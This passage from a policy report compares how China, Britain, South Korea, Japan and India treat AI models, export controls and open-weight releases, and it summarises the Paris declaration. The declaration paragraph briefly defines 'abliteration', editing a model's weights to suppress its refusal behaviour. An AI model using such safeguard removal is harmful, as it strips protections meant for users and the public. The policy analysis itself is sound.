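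According to Webster, China gains from open models because they put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and challenge the high prices of American laboratories. They also suit companies that are short of chips, as Moonshot was.

He doubts that fear of dissidents would make Beijing stop the releases. A dissident who ran a model privately would still need to reach other people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. He thinks hacking is a more plausible reason for a change of policy, since a published Chinese model can be used to attack Chinese targets. Beijing could already stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means, so he infers that officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

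### A register for exports

Chinese officials were already discussing new export limits in the summer, in meetings that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), invited comments until 15 November but imposed a registration rule immediately. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and must state who will receive it, in which country and for what purpose.

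That form suits a sale to one customer better than a public download, because nobody can list in advance who will download a model. Officials still seem to expect publishers to use it. A social media account linked to state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

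The Commerce Ministry's spokesman explained how the final rules would treat the main ways of taking a model abroad:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs an export licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
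| Publishes restricted technology as open source | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Not covered |

The spokesman said automatic licences would let companies export almost as soon as they reported. So for now, reporting is more like giving notice than asking for permission. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after registration began.

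But the list could become much stricter without a new law. If officials stopped granting automatic licences for open releases, companies would have to wait for approval before publishing. China would then have something close to the pre-release licence that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, though it would use the licence to protect a national lead in technology as well as to prevent harm. China could also use it to carry out any agreement with the United States to block dangerous releases.

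It is less clear which technologies the draft would cover. It would forbid exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws. A general model like Kimi can do some of both. A ban limited to specialised tools would hardly affect open-weight models, but one that covered any sufficiently capable model could stop the strongest ones from being published at all. The spokesman said that most of the listed technologies have specific technical limits and that the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export, which suggests the narrower reading.

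### Infrastructure as the thing to protect

China has a separate legal regime for critical information infrastructure, based on its Cybersecurity Law and on regulations that took effect in September 2021. It covers important networks and information systems in fields such as energy, transport, water, finance and government services if their destruction, loss of function or a data leak would seriously endanger national security, the economy or the public interest. China's definition is broader than the American one because it mentions leaks, but both concern damage to the system.

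The regulator for each industry decides which systems qualify and notifies their operators. An operator must then set up a dedicated security team, check the backgrounds of key staff, test its security at least once a year and report serious incidents. If a purchase of network products or services could affect national security, the government must review it first.

A state power company that uses a DeepSeek model to help run its grid would have these duties because it runs the grid. DeepSeek would not acquire them by publishing the model's weights. A large cloud company that hosts the model might have them, since public communications and information services are among the listed fields.

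The October draft connects this regime to export controls. The spokesman justified the limits on malicious-code technology partly by citing the danger to critical information infrastructure. The draft would also ban exports of core technology for AI agents that serve such infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Chinese policy therefore treats AI as both a possible threat to infrastructure and a part of it, but does not classify published models as infrastructure.

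### Britain's data centres and banks

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside services such as energy and water. It promised their operators closer support from the security agencies and help in recovering from incidents. Like an American designation, this did not introduce a licensing requirement or new safety standards.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would legally require operators of most data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt to manage security risks and report serious incidents. These duties concern the building and the computing service, so they would apply equally to a data centre running an open-weight model such as Kimi, a closed model or payroll software. They would not apply to a model's publisher.

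Britain's powers over suppliers to financial firms come closer to the critical-infrastructure approach. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators can then make rules for those services, demand information and investigate. Their rules took effect in January 2025 and require designated companies to test how well they would cope with disruption.

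If ten large banks used one closed model through its developer's API to detect fraud, the Treasury could designate the developer, because an outage would affect all ten at once. If they rented Kimi from one cloud company, the Treasury could designate that company. But if each bank ran its own copy of Kimi, the Treasury couldn't designate Moonshot, because Moonshot wouldn't be providing a service. The regulators could still make the banks test the model and prepare a replacement, which is probably more useful than an order to Moonshot in Beijing.

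This power only helps if the Treasury uses it, and in January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed making it an offence to create, possess or supply an AI image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material. The bill's definition of a generator covered information in electronic form, which would include model weights. Governments rarely have a good reason to ban private possession of a model, but they do here because a model adapted for this purpose has no legitimate use for the public. The same approach would work badly for a general model that can write both software and malware.

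### Three Asian approaches

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, attaches duties to both models and uses. A developer of an AI system trained with more computing power than a threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A government decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and adds further conditions. Companies that supply AI for "high-impact" uses, such as medical devices, hiring, lending and drinking water, must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and keep records.

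The act has no exemption for open-source models. A company that develops an AI system and provides it to others is an AI business operator, whether or not it charges. A Korean publisher of a large enough model would therefore have the same lifelong duty as a closed developer and, as under European law, would have difficulty fulfilling it for copies on other people's machines. The firm that fine-tuned a model for the heart clinic would have the duties for high-impact AI.

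The act also formally covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and it requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But the maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Japan chose much lighter rules. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give the companies guidance or advice, but the act gives it no power to fine them or block a release. The act sets no compute threshold and does not treat models with published weights differently.

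India briefly tried something closer to a licence. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry advised online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups objected, and two weeks later the ministry revised its advice to ask for labels instead. The episode shows the risk of basing a permission rule on vague criteria, since almost every new model is "under-tested" in some respect.

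India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for the time being. In February 2026, India amended its internet rules to require online services that let people create realistic fake images, audio or video to label that content. The requirement covers a website that runs an open image model for the public. It doesn't cover someone who runs the same model at home, because that person isn't providing an online service, although a social network must still deal with what they post there.

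### What governments have said together

In July 2026, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group, whose members include the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, met in Chengdu. APEC's Chengdu Statement (2026) encouraged members to support open-source models that use "strong security assurance through development and deployment". APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) repeated the wording the next day.

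Washington and Beijing both accepted this language even though American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. The statement was easy to accept partly because it left out the difficult details, such as how to define strong security assurance, who should check it, and what to do with a model that lacked it.

The Paris Call of 9 November, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), deals with open weights more directly. In it, developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. The text names "abliteration", a technique that finds the pattern inside a model associated with refusing requests and edits the weights to suppress it.

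In the declaration, developers "commit" to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting models down, but only "acknowledge" the danger of removed safeguards. The shutdown promise covers only operations within their control, so it excludes copies that other people have downloaded. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

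Nine governments, including Britain, Japan, France and Canada, signed the declaration, as did nine companies. The companies include Mistral and OpenAI, which publish open models, and Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading them. The United States, China, South Korea and India did not sign, nor did any of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models.

The table compares the five countries' own rules.

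| Country | What triggers duties | Who bears them | How published weights are handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the mainland public | The service provider | Publishing alone probably triggers no duties |
| China, export rules | Transferring or licensing listed technology abroad | The exporter | Registration now; automatic licences proposed for open releases; technology already public is excluded |
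| United Kingdom | Treasury designation of a critical supplier to finance | The supplier | A file isn't a service, but a host could be designated |
| South Korea | Training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with other conditions; high-impact uses | Developers and companies that supply AI products | No exemption |
| Japan | Developing or using AI in business | Businesses, with no fines under the AI act | No separate treatment |
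| India | Offering certain online services, such as tools for making realistic fakes | The online service | No separate duty for publishing |
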